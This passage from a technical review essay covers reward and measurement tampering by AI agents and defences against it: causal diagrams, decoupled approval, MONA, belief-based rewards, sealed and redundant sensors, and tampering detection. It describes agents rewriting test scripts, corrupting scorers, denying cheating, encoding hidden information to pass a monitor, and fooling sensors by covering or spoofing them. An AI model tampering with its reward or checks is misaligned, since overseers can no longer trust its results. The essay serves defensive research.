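What training reinforced is enough to explain much of this behavior, without any further motive. The simulated hand did not know it was deceiving anyone. The agents in REALab behaved differently depending on whether they were trained for long-term reward or for the next step's approval, as one would expect if each had simply learned whatever its training reinforced.

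The July agents are harder to explain this way, because they spent days investigating a scorer they had never trained against. This looks a little like Cohen's prediction that a capable agent will want to find out where its reward comes from. However, they were in an evaluation, where a high score would not necessarily have led to any reward. They may have carried over a habit of passing tests by any means, or taken "get the scorer to accept this" as their actual assignment. An agent that valued the score for its own sake would have acted much the same way.

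Under Turner's test, a system is a reward optimizer only if it consistently chooses the signal over the task, across varied tasks. The July agents acted on the signal, but only in a single evaluation. Gray Swan's scenarios are more varied, but its published rate combines tampering with other kinds of cheating. The evidence shows that some agents will work hard to corrupt a measurement, but it doesn't establish that they value the measurement itself.

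The UK results make misunderstanding a less likely explanation, since a model that denies cheating may know that its users would object. But a model can also misdescribe its behavior because it doesn't know what it did.

### From files to chips

None of the language-model cases involved physical tampering. The agents edited files, ran commands, sent messages and broke into other computers, all of which software normally allows once an agent has access. Rewriting a test script shows that an agent will tamper if it can, but not that it could flip a bit in a memory chip or send a false signal into a sensor.

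Hardware tricks also tend to be less reliable, which makes them harder to learn by trial and error. In *Checking the Checkers*, a scorer wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model being trained learned to exploit this error, and its rate of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When an error of this kind worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it, presumably because it already got more reward by answering honestly. A memory fault that works once in a thousand attempts would be rewarded far less often than that.

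An agent that plans could still think an attack that rarely works is worth trying, particularly if one success would give it lasting control. The July incident gives some reason to think an agent would make the effort, because OpenAI's agents worked on the scorer for days, and GPUThor's search for weak memory cells took only about four days. But hundreds of agents could share the work on the scorer and learn from each failed attempt, which is harder when a mistake can crash the card.

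## Goals defined over the world instead of the signal

The agents that learned to tamper did so because their training rewarded whatever number came out of the reward process. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely against a very capable agent. They want to change what an agent maximizes so that it gains nothing by tampering, however capable it becomes.

### Paths from action to reward

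Everitt and colleagues compare such proposals using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. A small diagram of the cleaning robot has two routes from its action to its reward:

- action → floor → picture → reward
- action → lens → picture → reward

An agent can gain by influencing a variable only if that variable lies on a path from one of the agent's actions to a reward. The floor and the lens both lie on such paths, but a scratch on the robot's mast doesn't, because no arrow leads from the scratch to the reward. A designer wants to keep the path through the floor, which the robot uses when it cleans, and cut the path through the lens, which it uses when it tampers with its input.

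The rule can only show that a motive is absent. If a reward function already gives every state the maximum score, the path through the lens still exists, but the robot gains nothing by using it. The diagram is also reliable only if its arrows are correct and complete, and the evolved circuits depended on physical paths that no designer had drawn.

Dotted arrows show what the agent can observe when it acts. Suppose the robot has a second camera that it uses only for steering. Every path from that camera to the reward passes through the robot's later actions. In such cases, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative, so the robot might wipe the lens but would have no reason to cover it.

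### Judging plans by the present reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered reward function tampering while designing "Gödel machines", programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. In his solution, the agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores that future with its current reward function. If Θ_t stands for the reward function's settings at time t, an ordinary agent choosing at time k maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future states S_t, while Schmidhuber's agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k).

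The table applies this to the cleaning robot, which has twelve dirty patches and twelve steps. It also includes a third method, which scores the floor itself.

| Plan | Predicted readings of the register | Present program, run on the predicted pictures | Present standard, applied to the predicted floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean one patch per step | −66 | −66 | −66 |
| Overwrite the register with 0 | 0 | −144 | −144 |
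| Cover the lens | 0 | 0 | −144 |

If the robot scores predicted pictures with its present program, overwriting the register is the worst plan, because the robot predicts twelve pictures of a dirty floor. Covering the lens still works, because the robot correctly predicts black pictures and the program gives those a perfect score.

An agent of this kind may have a different reward function tomorrow, which makes its behavior inconsistent. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the faulty reward function favors rocks at first, so the agent may push rocks into the goal area and then push them out again after a correction. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to handle this inconsistency.

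One design accounts for future changes to its reward function. It doesn't touch the square that would alter the function, but it avoids the user, because a corrected agent would stop collecting rocks. The other design plans as if its current reward function will control all its later actions, so it neither avoids the user nor touches the square. An ordinary reward-maximizer would set the values of rocks and diamonds to +1 and collect both.

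An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function doesn't prepare for them. If it currently values rocks, it could push a diamond into a corner, where it can't get behind the diamond to push it out, and then receive a reward function that values diamonds. It also won't protect a sound reward function from accidents. An agent that anticipates changes would protect it, but would also prevent the repair of a function that a bit flip had already damaged.

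These results assume that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the reward function's own settings. They also assume that the function is "private", which is the hardest condition to meet. For the agent that anticipates change, the function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

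### A test with trained agents

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* turns the idea into a training method. When an experience brings a surprising reward, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both using the agent's current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower.

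In one test, a switch changed the reward for a rock from −1 to +10, while a diamond was still worth +1. The agent kept collecting diamonds. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents using the method did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

However, the method needs starting data free of tampering. In one grid world, 300 steps of practice without the shortcut were enough, but with no practice the agent did no better than an ordinary learner. A much simpler method, freezing the reward estimate after practice, did as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed where the frozen estimate contained errors, so checking each experience has some benefit.

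If the current estimate of a policy's value is never wrong by more than ε, accepting an experience provably lowers true performance by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. But this limit applies to one experience at a time, so small losses could add up over thousands of them. The extra training and scoring made the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

### Rewards over whole histories

Covering the lens works because the counting program processes one picture at a time. A history-based reward function uses every action and observation so far. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed way of behaving reliably completes the task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids input tampering. It can check whether the agent behaved in exactly that way and give reward only if it did.

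In the grid where the agent can add false diamonds to its own view, the history-based function rewards the agent only for moving one step up, one step right and then stopping. This prevents the agent from earning reward with false diamonds, but an engineer who knew the right steps could program them directly. A useful reward function has to identify finished work and let the agent work out how to do it.

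The cleaning robot's designers might reward each patch of dirt that disappears from the camera picture while the brush is over it. A black picture or a still photograph would then earn nothing. A video of a brush removing dirt, played on a screen in front of the camera, would still earn a full score unless the reward function also checked for the arm movements that put the screen there.

History-based rewards don't prevent reward function tampering, because the original function can't penalize anything after the agent has replaced it. To prevent this tampering, designers would also have to make the agent evaluate its plans with its current reward function.

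Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value* is an early source for this approach. Dewey proposed "observation-utility maximizers", which judge a future by everything the agent would have done and observed in it. He also described an agent that is unsure what it should value. *value learners and wireheading*, a forum post, explains this second agent with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to your home or to your workplace. The drone gives each possible goal a probability and updates the probabilities as it learns more. To judge a plan, it uses

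value = Σ P(future | plan) · Σ P(goal | future) · U_goal(future).

It therefore judges each future by the goals that the evidence in that future would support, which may give it a reason to influence the evidence. Suppose your home is closer, and the drone can send a confusing message that gets you to answer "home". If its updating rule treats the answer as reliable, sending the message makes its job easier. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes influencing evidence in this way from direct wireheading, in which the agent deludes itself to satisfy a utility function it already has.

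A better rule would discount an answer that the drone had caused. But the drone never observes your true goal, so it can't learn from data how your answers relate to it. Everitt and colleagues point out that the designer has to specify this relationship, and that one common choice, assuming people are roughly rational, doesn't cover data the agent has tampered with. Even with a perfect rule, the agent may seek more information than people want to give, and might, for example, forcefully interrogate its user.

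### Why Hibbard's agent leaves the box off

The last column of the robot's table requires a belief-based reward, which depends on the agent's estimate of the world instead of its latest sensor reading. Hibbard proposed this idea and called it "model-based utility functions". In his example, his dogs are out of sight and he can't hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges their happiness from that belief.

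Hibbard's agent first learns a model q of its environment from its history h. It then calculates

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

where z is a possible history of the model's internal states. If the cleaning robot thinks there is a 90% chance of twelve dirty patches and a 10% chance of eleven, its utility is −11.9. Covering the lens doesn't improve that number, because the robot knows why the picture went black.

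Hibbard also argues that such an agent has a reason to keep its observations accurate. In one of his examples, a bit in the environment keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent earns 1 for each step on which it predicts the bit correctly. If it watches the bit, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it uses a delusion box to replace what it sees, its average drops to 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

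This reason holds only if the environment is partly unpredictable. In a deterministic world, an agent that had learned the rules could predict the bit forever without looking, so it would neither lose nor gain anything by using the box. Unlike Hibbard's agent, the cleaning robot isn't rewarded for accurate beliefs, so it has a reason to see the floor only as long as that helps it clean.

Hibbard supports his argument with two examples but gives no general proof. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives a more general result, that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the world outside its delusions. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that his approach needs an accurate model of the world, but replies that an inaccurate model would cause much simpler failures than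 wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Large errors would cause such failures, but an agent searching for plans with high utility will tend to find the small errors that make a bad plan look good.

In the grid with false diamonds, adding a fifth one clears the agent's view, so its later observations may reveal where the real diamonds are. A model that has to predict those observations must therefore keep track of the real diamonds, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that a belief-based reward can solve the problem there. If the false diamonds were permanent and nothing else ever revealed the real ones, the model could predict future observations without keeping track of the real diamonds, and its beliefs about them might be inaccurate.

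The formal result again favors an agent that ignores future changes. Such an agent has no reason to alter its predictive model if its reward function is fixed and the model is private. An agent that anticipates changes may want to preserve its present model, and could therefore resist training that would make the model more accurate.

### Finding "clean floor" in a learned model

A belief-based reward needs something in the agent's model that stands for a clean floor. For a chess program, a designer can write both the model and the goal in advance. A robot in an ordinary room has to learn its model, so its designer can't know how the model will represent dirt. Hibbard proposes that the designer write a specification, perhaps with text and images, and have the agent match it to something in its learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking.

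This works in one of Hibbard's toy examples because the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and there is only one. A specification of a clean floor could match several things. Suppose a technician labels thousands of pictures as clean or dirty. The robot's model may represent the dirt on the floor, the dirt visible to the camera, and the answer the technician would give. If these agree in every labeled picture, the labels can't show which one the designers meant. Cohen's camera hypothesis involves the same ambiguity, but here it is in the designers' specification. A few pictures taken through a cloth and labeled "dirty" would rule out the dirt visible to the camera, but they wouldn't distinguish the dirt on the floor from the technician's answer.

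*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* reports a 2026 test in which part of this problem appeared. In a grid world called Tomato Watering, the agent should water tomatoes that keep drying out, but it can step on a bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato. The method judges plans by the agent's present goal, but it prevented this only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes. They also had to make sure that the goal was about the tomatoes rather than their appearance. Most of the other tests also used the true rules of the environment to score plans, though a learned model worked in one simple grid.

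### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Uesato and colleagues remove the motive to tamper in a different way, without requiring the agent to have a model of the world. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. Training uses only that answer, so an action that corrupts the feedback doesn't benefit from doing so.

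Suppose the agent is equally likely to clean or to press a button that adds 10 to any feedback it receives. The supervisor would give 1 for cleaning and 0 for pressing the button. With ordinary approval, the agent asks for feedback on the action it takes.

| Average feedback on | Ordinary approval | Decoupled approval | Decoupled, but the button raises only feedback about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
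| Cleaning | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Pressing the button | 10 | 5 | 5 |

With decoupling, the agent presses the button on half of all steps, no matter which action it asks about. The false reward therefore adds an average of 5 to both rows, and cleaning stays ahead by 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that if tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every possible question, training changes the policy, on average, just as it would with uncorrupted feedback.

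The last column breaks that condition. For example, a robot could persuade its supervisor that persuasion is a good idea. If the agent presses such a button with probability p, the average feedback on pressing is 10p, so cleaning gets higher average feedback only while p is below 10%. An agent that rarely tampers at first could therefore still learn to avoid tampering. Uesato and colleagues suspect that something like this helped in their experiments, where the condition didn't strictly hold.

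In the simulated room with the reward blocks, decoupling cut tampering by more than half with both algorithms. Average true scores also rose, from 13.4 to 13.7 with one algorithm and from 9.5 to 11.9 with the other. The supervisor didn't penalize tampering, so the improvement came from how the agent collected feedback.

However, the supervisor was a neural network that had learned from the true rewards. A person would have to judge the long-term effects of an action that the agent may never take, and the experiment can't show how well people would do that.

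### Approval that looks ahead

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) test a related approach. Their agent maximizes only its immediate reward, but that reward includes a supervisor's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn a long task because the supervisor looks ahead for it. In a causal influence diagram, no path leads from the agent's action to a later reward that it is trying to maximize, so it has no reason to prepare a trick whose benefit comes later.

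One test, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push two boxes into the hole. Even if this took 50 extra steps, the agent would lose only 0.5 points and gain 1 from the second box.

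An ordinary learner blocked the camera, but an agent trained with MONA, which uses a one-step horizon, did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the experiment and found tampering rates of 91.5% with ordinary training and 0.0% with MONA. That comparison used ideal supervisor approval, so the 0.0% rate is a best case.

The protection can disappear if approval depends on results. In another test, an agent had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that followed from its summaries, it learned to hint at nationality through tone. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want supervisors to judge whether a plan looks good without observing its results, but then the agent won't learn good plans that its supervisor doesn't understand.

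MONA doesn't prevent one-step tricks, and the cleaning robot can drop a cloth over its lens in one step. This trick still works if the supervisor judges the action afterward through the robot's camera. It probably fails if the supervisor judges a description of the action beforehand, though the agent then has a reason to make the description misleading.

### Memory is part of the world

Everitt and colleagues call a reward function or predictive model private if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. In their diagrams, the agent can still change its future reward function, but they show that a suitably designed agent gains nothing by doing so. In his proof that an agent won't modify its own goals, Hibbard makes the stronger assumption that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program.

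A real reward function is stored in a memory chip, where people and other programs can read it. Suppose a technician checks the robot's settings before deciding whether to unlock a cupboard of better brushes. The diagram then needs another path:

action → stored reward function → technician's decision → brushes → floor → reward

A robot that judges plans by its present reward function could still gain by changing the stored one, if the change makes the robot look more trustworthy. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The robot's aim would be to influence whoever reads the stored function, not to raise its reward directly.

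Timing is another difficulty. In the diagrams, the present reward function is fixed before the agent acts, so no action can affect it. A physical planner takes time to compare plans and may read the function from memory thousands of times in the process. A bit flip partway through would change the standard it uses to judge the plans. The agent has no motive to cause the flip, but a training algorithm that received the false score would still strengthen whatever had produced it.

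The most serious problem may be that a capable robot's model of the room would include the robot's own computer. "The floor is clean" could then refer to either the floor itself or a pattern in the robot's memory. A planner that predicts the future state of the floor and scores it has no incentive to alter that pattern. But if a planner has learned to predict and score what its belief memory will contain, it has an incentive to write to that memory, just as an ordinary agent has an incentive to write to its reward register. The two planners would behave alike until tampering became possible, so ordinary testing might not distinguish them.

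A designer can specify the safer planner, but training may produce the less safe one. Everitt and colleagues analyze the objective that designers give an agent, but not what a trained network might pursue instead. Farquhar and colleagues say their method removes the incentive training would create but can't guarantee how the trained agent behaves.

Hibbard acknowledges that because an agent must exist in the physical universe, "there is no provable constraint on its future behavior". Everitt and colleagues assume that agents have private reward functions and models, and leave agents without them to later work. They argue that stating this assumption at least lets designers judge case by case how badly a real system violates it.

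The newer experiments don't test the assumption. In the 2026 grid worlds, the agent could move boxes, flip switches and step on a bucket, but the program that checked its experiences ran outside the grid. In Camera Dropbox, the agent could block the camera but couldn't touch the source of its approval. The simulated room with the reward blocks comes closer to a test, but the agent still couldn't reach its own policy or training algorithm. A direct test would also put the agent's reward model and beliefs into objects that it could move.

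## Protected hardware and extra sensors

A carefully chosen goal protects the reward process only if training produces an agent that has that goal. Engineers can also take away the means to tamper by separating the reward process from the agent, sealing the parts of that process, signing its messages and adding sensors whose readings can be checked against one another.

### What each measure protects

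Isolation means scoring the agent on a computer that it can't control. Suppose the cleaning robot's designers move the counting program and the reward register to a computer in a locked cabinet in another building. This rules out Rowhammer and protects the reward computation and the register, along with the learning update if the training algorithm runs there too. But the computer still has to accept pictures from the robot, so a bug in the program that opens them could give the robot access to the computer.

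Tamper-evident parts reveal interference without preventing it. A seal on the camera housing breaks if the robot opens the housing. A more elaborate housing stores a secret key and erases it when opened. Both cover the transducer and the wiring inside. A seal works only if someone checks it before the reward counts, because an agent that optimizes only for the current episode loses nothing when a technician finds the broken seal a week later.

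Signatures protect the link between the camera and the cabinet. The camera uses its secret key to compute a signature, a short code, from the picture and the time, and the cabinet rejects any picture that doesn't match its signature. If the signature didn't cover the time, the robot could resend yesterday's picture of a clean floor with its valid signature. *ZK-SenseLM* (2025), a design for sensing with radio signals, also attaches a cryptographic proof to each decision, tying it to a particular model and threshold. In simulated attacks, the system accepted no replays and no decisions made with a lowered threshold or an outdated model. Such a proof would reveal a change to the cleaning robot's threshold for "dirty".

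A signed reading can still be false. If the robot tapes a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens, the camera takes a picture of the photograph and signs it with the right key. The signature establishes which camera took the picture and when, but not what was in front of it. Similarly, if sound or light drives the transducer to produce a false reading, the sensor signs that reading too.

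| Measure | What it protects | Tampering that still works |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring computer | reward computation, register, learning update | falsifying the picture before it arrives |
| Seals and self-erasing keys | transducer and wiring inside the housing | anything outside the housing |
| Signed readings | link | a staged scene, or stray energy in the transducer |
| Several unlike sensors | scene and transducer | fooling enough of the sensors at once |

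### Two votes out of three

Suppose three sensors each report whether the floor is clean, and the reward follows the majority. Each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The vote fails if exactly two sensors are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

That is about 0.03%, so the vote fails about 34 times less often than a single sensor.

Now suppose that something fools all three sensors at once 0.5% of the time. If they are identical cameras, it could be a broken ceiling light, since a black picture contains no dirty patches. The vote then fails with probability

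0.005 + 0.995 × 0.000298 = 0.0053,

or about 0.53%. The shared cause accounts for 94% of these failures, so adding more cameras of the same kind barely helps.

| Sensors | Independent errors only | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One camera | 1% | 1.5% (shared cause at 0.5%) |
| Three cameras | 0.03% | 0.53% (shared cause at 0.5%) |
| Five cameras | 0.001% | 0.50% (shared cause at 0.5%) |
| Three unlike sensors | 0.03% | 0.08% (shared cause at 0.05%) |

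The last row could describe a camera, a scale under the dust bin and a microphone that picks up grit passing the brush. Darkness affects only the camera, so the assumed rate of errors with a shared cause is ten times lower.

Using different kinds of sensors also helps because a real change often has effects that other sensors can detect. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes an anomaly in a measurement, which changes only that reading, from an anomaly in the underlying process, which can affect everything downstream. For example, cleaning the floor makes the dust bin heavier, so if the camera shows a clean floor but the bin weighs the same as before, the picture is probably wrong. The paper's model assumes that anomalies occur independently. This is reasonable for broken sensors but not for a tampering agent, which has a reason to add weight to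 the bin if it has falsified the picture.

### An agent that chooses its target

The 0.03% figure covers only accidental failures. A robot that can fool two sensors can make the vote fail at any time, however rarely those sensors fail by themselves. The useful measure is therefore the difficulty of the easiest way to fool enough sensors.

Suppose the robot needs one step to cover the camera, three to load the bin with something heavy, and 20 to find a recording of grit and play it to the microphone. If the reward requires only a majority of the sensors to agree, the robot can tamper in four steps by fooling the camera and the bin sensor. Making the microphone a thousand times harder to fool wouldn't change this, because the robot doesn't need to fool it. If the reward requires all three sensors to agree, tampering takes 24 steps. Cleaning the room takes 12, so a robot that gets its reward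 in the fewest steps would tamper under the majority rule and clean under the unanimous one.

Under the unanimous rule, one faulty sensor is enough to deny the robot a reward it has earned. With the error rates above, this would happen about 3% of the time. The designers could send a technician whenever the sensors disagree. Honest work would then lead to an inspection about 3% of the time, and tampering that fooled only one or two sensors would also trigger an inspection.

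Adding sensors makes tampering harder only if each one takes a separate trick to fool. Turning off one light switch, for example, fools three identical cameras. The forum post *some hacky elk ideas* similarly argues that sensors designers keep out of an AI's training data work best if faking them takes work unrelated to faking the others.

### The robot in the shower

An agent could also do the comparing itself, if it wanted its true reward and knew that some of its observed rewards might be false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, added a corruption function to the standard Markov decision process to study this. In state s the true reward is Ṙ(s), a number from 0 to 1, and the agent observes

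R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In the shower state, the corruption function C_s turns every true reward into an observed reward of 1.

An agent's regret is the true reward it misses by not knowing from the start which world it is in. Let M be a set of possible worlds, and suppose that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and that M allows every reward function and every corruption function. The no-free-lunch theorem then states that, for any policy π, starting state s₀ and time t,

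Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ · max Reg(M, π̌, s₀, t),

where Reg is the regret in the worst world for that policy and the maximum is over all policies π̌. Even the best policy can at most halve the worst-case regret of the worst one.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. If it earns a true total of G over t steps in one, it earns t − G in the other. Let B and W be the best and worst possible true totals in the first world. The agent's regret is B − G there and G − W in the mirror world. These add up to B − W, so at least one of them is (B − W)/2 or more. Applying this to the world with the largest gap between B and W gives the theorem.

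The robot can't escape the problem by leaving the shower and baking cakes, because the cake reward might be the false one. Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. The robot needs some assumption about its sensors that it can't get from the rewards.

One such assumption is that at most q states are corrupt. Even then, an ordinary reward-maximizer can do almost as badly as possible, losing an average of 0.9 reward per step in a world with ten states. An agent that treats its rewards only as evidence about the true reward can do equally badly, because it still has to decide which observed value looks best, and that value may come from a corrupt state. The robot learns the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so nothing ever contradicts the false reading.

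This changes if the agent can learn about a state's reward from other states. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and the agent can observe both rewards from either state. If it observes (0, 1) from both, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other rewards would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary learner observes only the reward of the state it is in. If it observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1).

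More generally, Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent seeking true reward has an average regret that falls to zero if it can observe each state's reward from a safe state or from more than 2q states. The proof assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other. With q = 1, three observers are enough, as in the two-out-of-three vote. For example, the household robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower deserves any reward.

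But the theorem takes q as fixed. If the robot rewires a sensor it carries, that sensor will be faulty in every room, and q grows to include them all. The theorem also applies only to an agent that aims to maximize the true reward. An ordinary reward-maximizer scored by a voting circuit would have no use for the extra evidence and would still get more reward by corrupting the vote.

If cross-checking isn't possible, the same paper suggests an agent that picks at random among states with high observed rewards. The researchers tested this in a small grid with one corrupt tile, where the observed reward was 1 and the true reward 0, and several good tiles worth 0.9. A standard learning algorithm averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. The best version of the randomizing agent averaged the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77, although its true reward varied widely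 between runs. The method depends on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. The AI predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible plan, then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. On video, replacing the diamond with a fake or putting a picture in front of the camera looks just as good as keeping the real diamond on its pedestal.

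The owners could install more cameras and point them at one another, but in principle no set of sensors can establish what happened, because different states of the vault can produce the same readings. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center, which published the thought experiment, describes an extreme case in which tiny machines take apart everything in the room and replace it with copies. If someone broke an egg to check, the machines could imitate the crack and produce a yolk in time.

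A much simpler trick can fool sensors of different kinds. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a grid where two cameras detect the color of the object in front of them and a pressure plate measures the weight on it. A robot could push a diamond-colored rock in front of each camera and a rock with the diamond's weight onto the plate. All three readings would then be the same as if the diamond were still there. The trick works because nothing checks whether the color and the weight belong to the same object.

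The same essay describes a thief who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. At 30 frames per second, the thief has 33 milliseconds, and a faster camera would allow less. The owners could make the swap harder still by putting a chip inside the diamond and having it answer a new coded question in every frame. But the answers would show only that the chip was there, so the owners would have to be sure that nobody could separate it from the diamond.

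Hiding some of the sensors might help, but the Alignment Research Center argues that the AI could find them or infer their positions from the owners' past behavior. A later inspection may also fail if the AI has already tampered with the instruments or the inspectors. An experiment designed by a second AI could create false evidence of tampering.

The essay claims that these failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Because they are possible, no defense is guaranteed to work against every AI, though a defense can be useful without that guarantee. Building an army of tiny machines is presumably far harder than guarding a diamond, but pushing three rocks may be easier than guarding one.

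### Looking for tampering inside the model

Christiano and colleagues would prefer to get the answer from the AI's own prediction model. If the model correctly predicts the video from a camera with a picture in front of it, the model must somehow represent the picture, even though no sensor shows that the picture is there.

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues ran an early test of whether such information can be recovered. One of their four datasets consists of short Python programs that simulate a robbery. A vault starts with a diamond in it, a protector and a robber each run a few lines of code, and three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In some programs the robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive because a rock of the same hardness is in its place and the other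 two checks have been altered.

The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then looked for a way to tell real successes from fake ones. They had simple examples that they knew were free of tampering, but no labeled examples of successful tampering. One of their better methods relied on disagreement between the measurements. Tampering sometimes fakes only some of them, and a detector trained on the model's internal activity in those cases may also recognize tampering that fakes them all.

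Four methods clearly beat simple baselines on the vault programs. On stories about an AI that has a profit target and sometimes fakes its results, the best method was far from perfect. No method beat the simplest baselines at identifying incorrect programs that passed their tests, but that dataset contained no failed tampering attempts that left strong evidence, so it may have been an unfair test of the methods. All the examples were fixed in advance, so nothing was trying to evade the detectors, which may have made the tests easier.

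Later results are mixed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others, a setup adapted from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained anomaly detectors on normal behavior on easy questions, then tested whether the detectors could flag the faulty rule on hard ones. They scored each detector by how often it gave a random faulty case a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector averaged 94% on Mistral 7B but only 79% on Llama 3.1 8B, where many results outside arithmetic were close to chance.

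People can also deliberately defeat such detectors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites several studies in which attackers disguised a model's internal activity, so its own method avoids examining that activity directly. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can modify some programs to include hidden triggers that no efficient detector can reliably catch. That result is about deliberate sabotage, and ordinary training may not hide anything so well. But an agent that trains against a detector may learn to evade it, as one did in REALab.

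### Making tampering cost more than the task

Everitt and colleagues (2021) expect isolation and encryption to eventually fail against a capable enough agent, but they give no proof. Their expectation is most convincing for the scene, where the agent has to be able to move things to do its job. It is less certain for the register. The programs that defeated memory protection and ECC ran on the same graphics card as their targets, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over a network. A scoring computer that shares no hardware with the agent and accepts only signed pictures would offer far fewer openings, although a capable agent might still persuade someone to unlock the cabinet that holds it.

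A defense that can be beaten may still be enough if tampering takes more work than the task. The cleaning robot had no reason to take 24 steps to fool three sensors when it could clean the room in 12. But if the floor gets dirty again every day and the trick stays in place, the robot needs 24 steps once to tamper or 12 steps a day to clean, so tampering takes fewer steps in total from the third day on. If a technician removes the trick every evening, cleaning takes fewer steps again, as long as the robot can't also deal with the technician in a few steps.

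The harder the task, the easier tampering is compared with honest work. Covering a lens takes one step whether the room has 12 dirty patches or 12,000, and if the task is impossible, any trick that works is easier than honest work. This is a serious weakness because people will want the most capable agents for the hardest tasks. Greater capability doesn't always favor tampering, since it makes honest work easier too, but there is no general reason to expect the effort needed for honest work to fall faster.

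Redundant sensors are more reliable against an agent that learns only by trial and error than against one that plans, because the first kind has to fool them by accident before it can learn to do so. If it fools each of three sensors independently in one episode out of 1,000, it would fool all three together about once in a billion episodes. It would fool two of them about three times in a million episodes, which a large training run could easily reach. These probabilities are the right measure of protection only when the agent discovers the tampering by accident. If it plans the tampering deliberately, the right measure is how much effort fooling the sensors would take.

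Christiano and colleagues support using many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them. They consider it dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to stop a powerful AI that is searching for ways to fool its owners. A designer who misjudges how hard one trick is for the AI may never find out, because the readings will look perfect.

Designers can reduce this danger by combining physical protection with a goal that weakens the motive to tamper, such as a belief-based reward. Locking the computer would also bring a real machine closer to having a private reward function, which the proofs about such goals assume.
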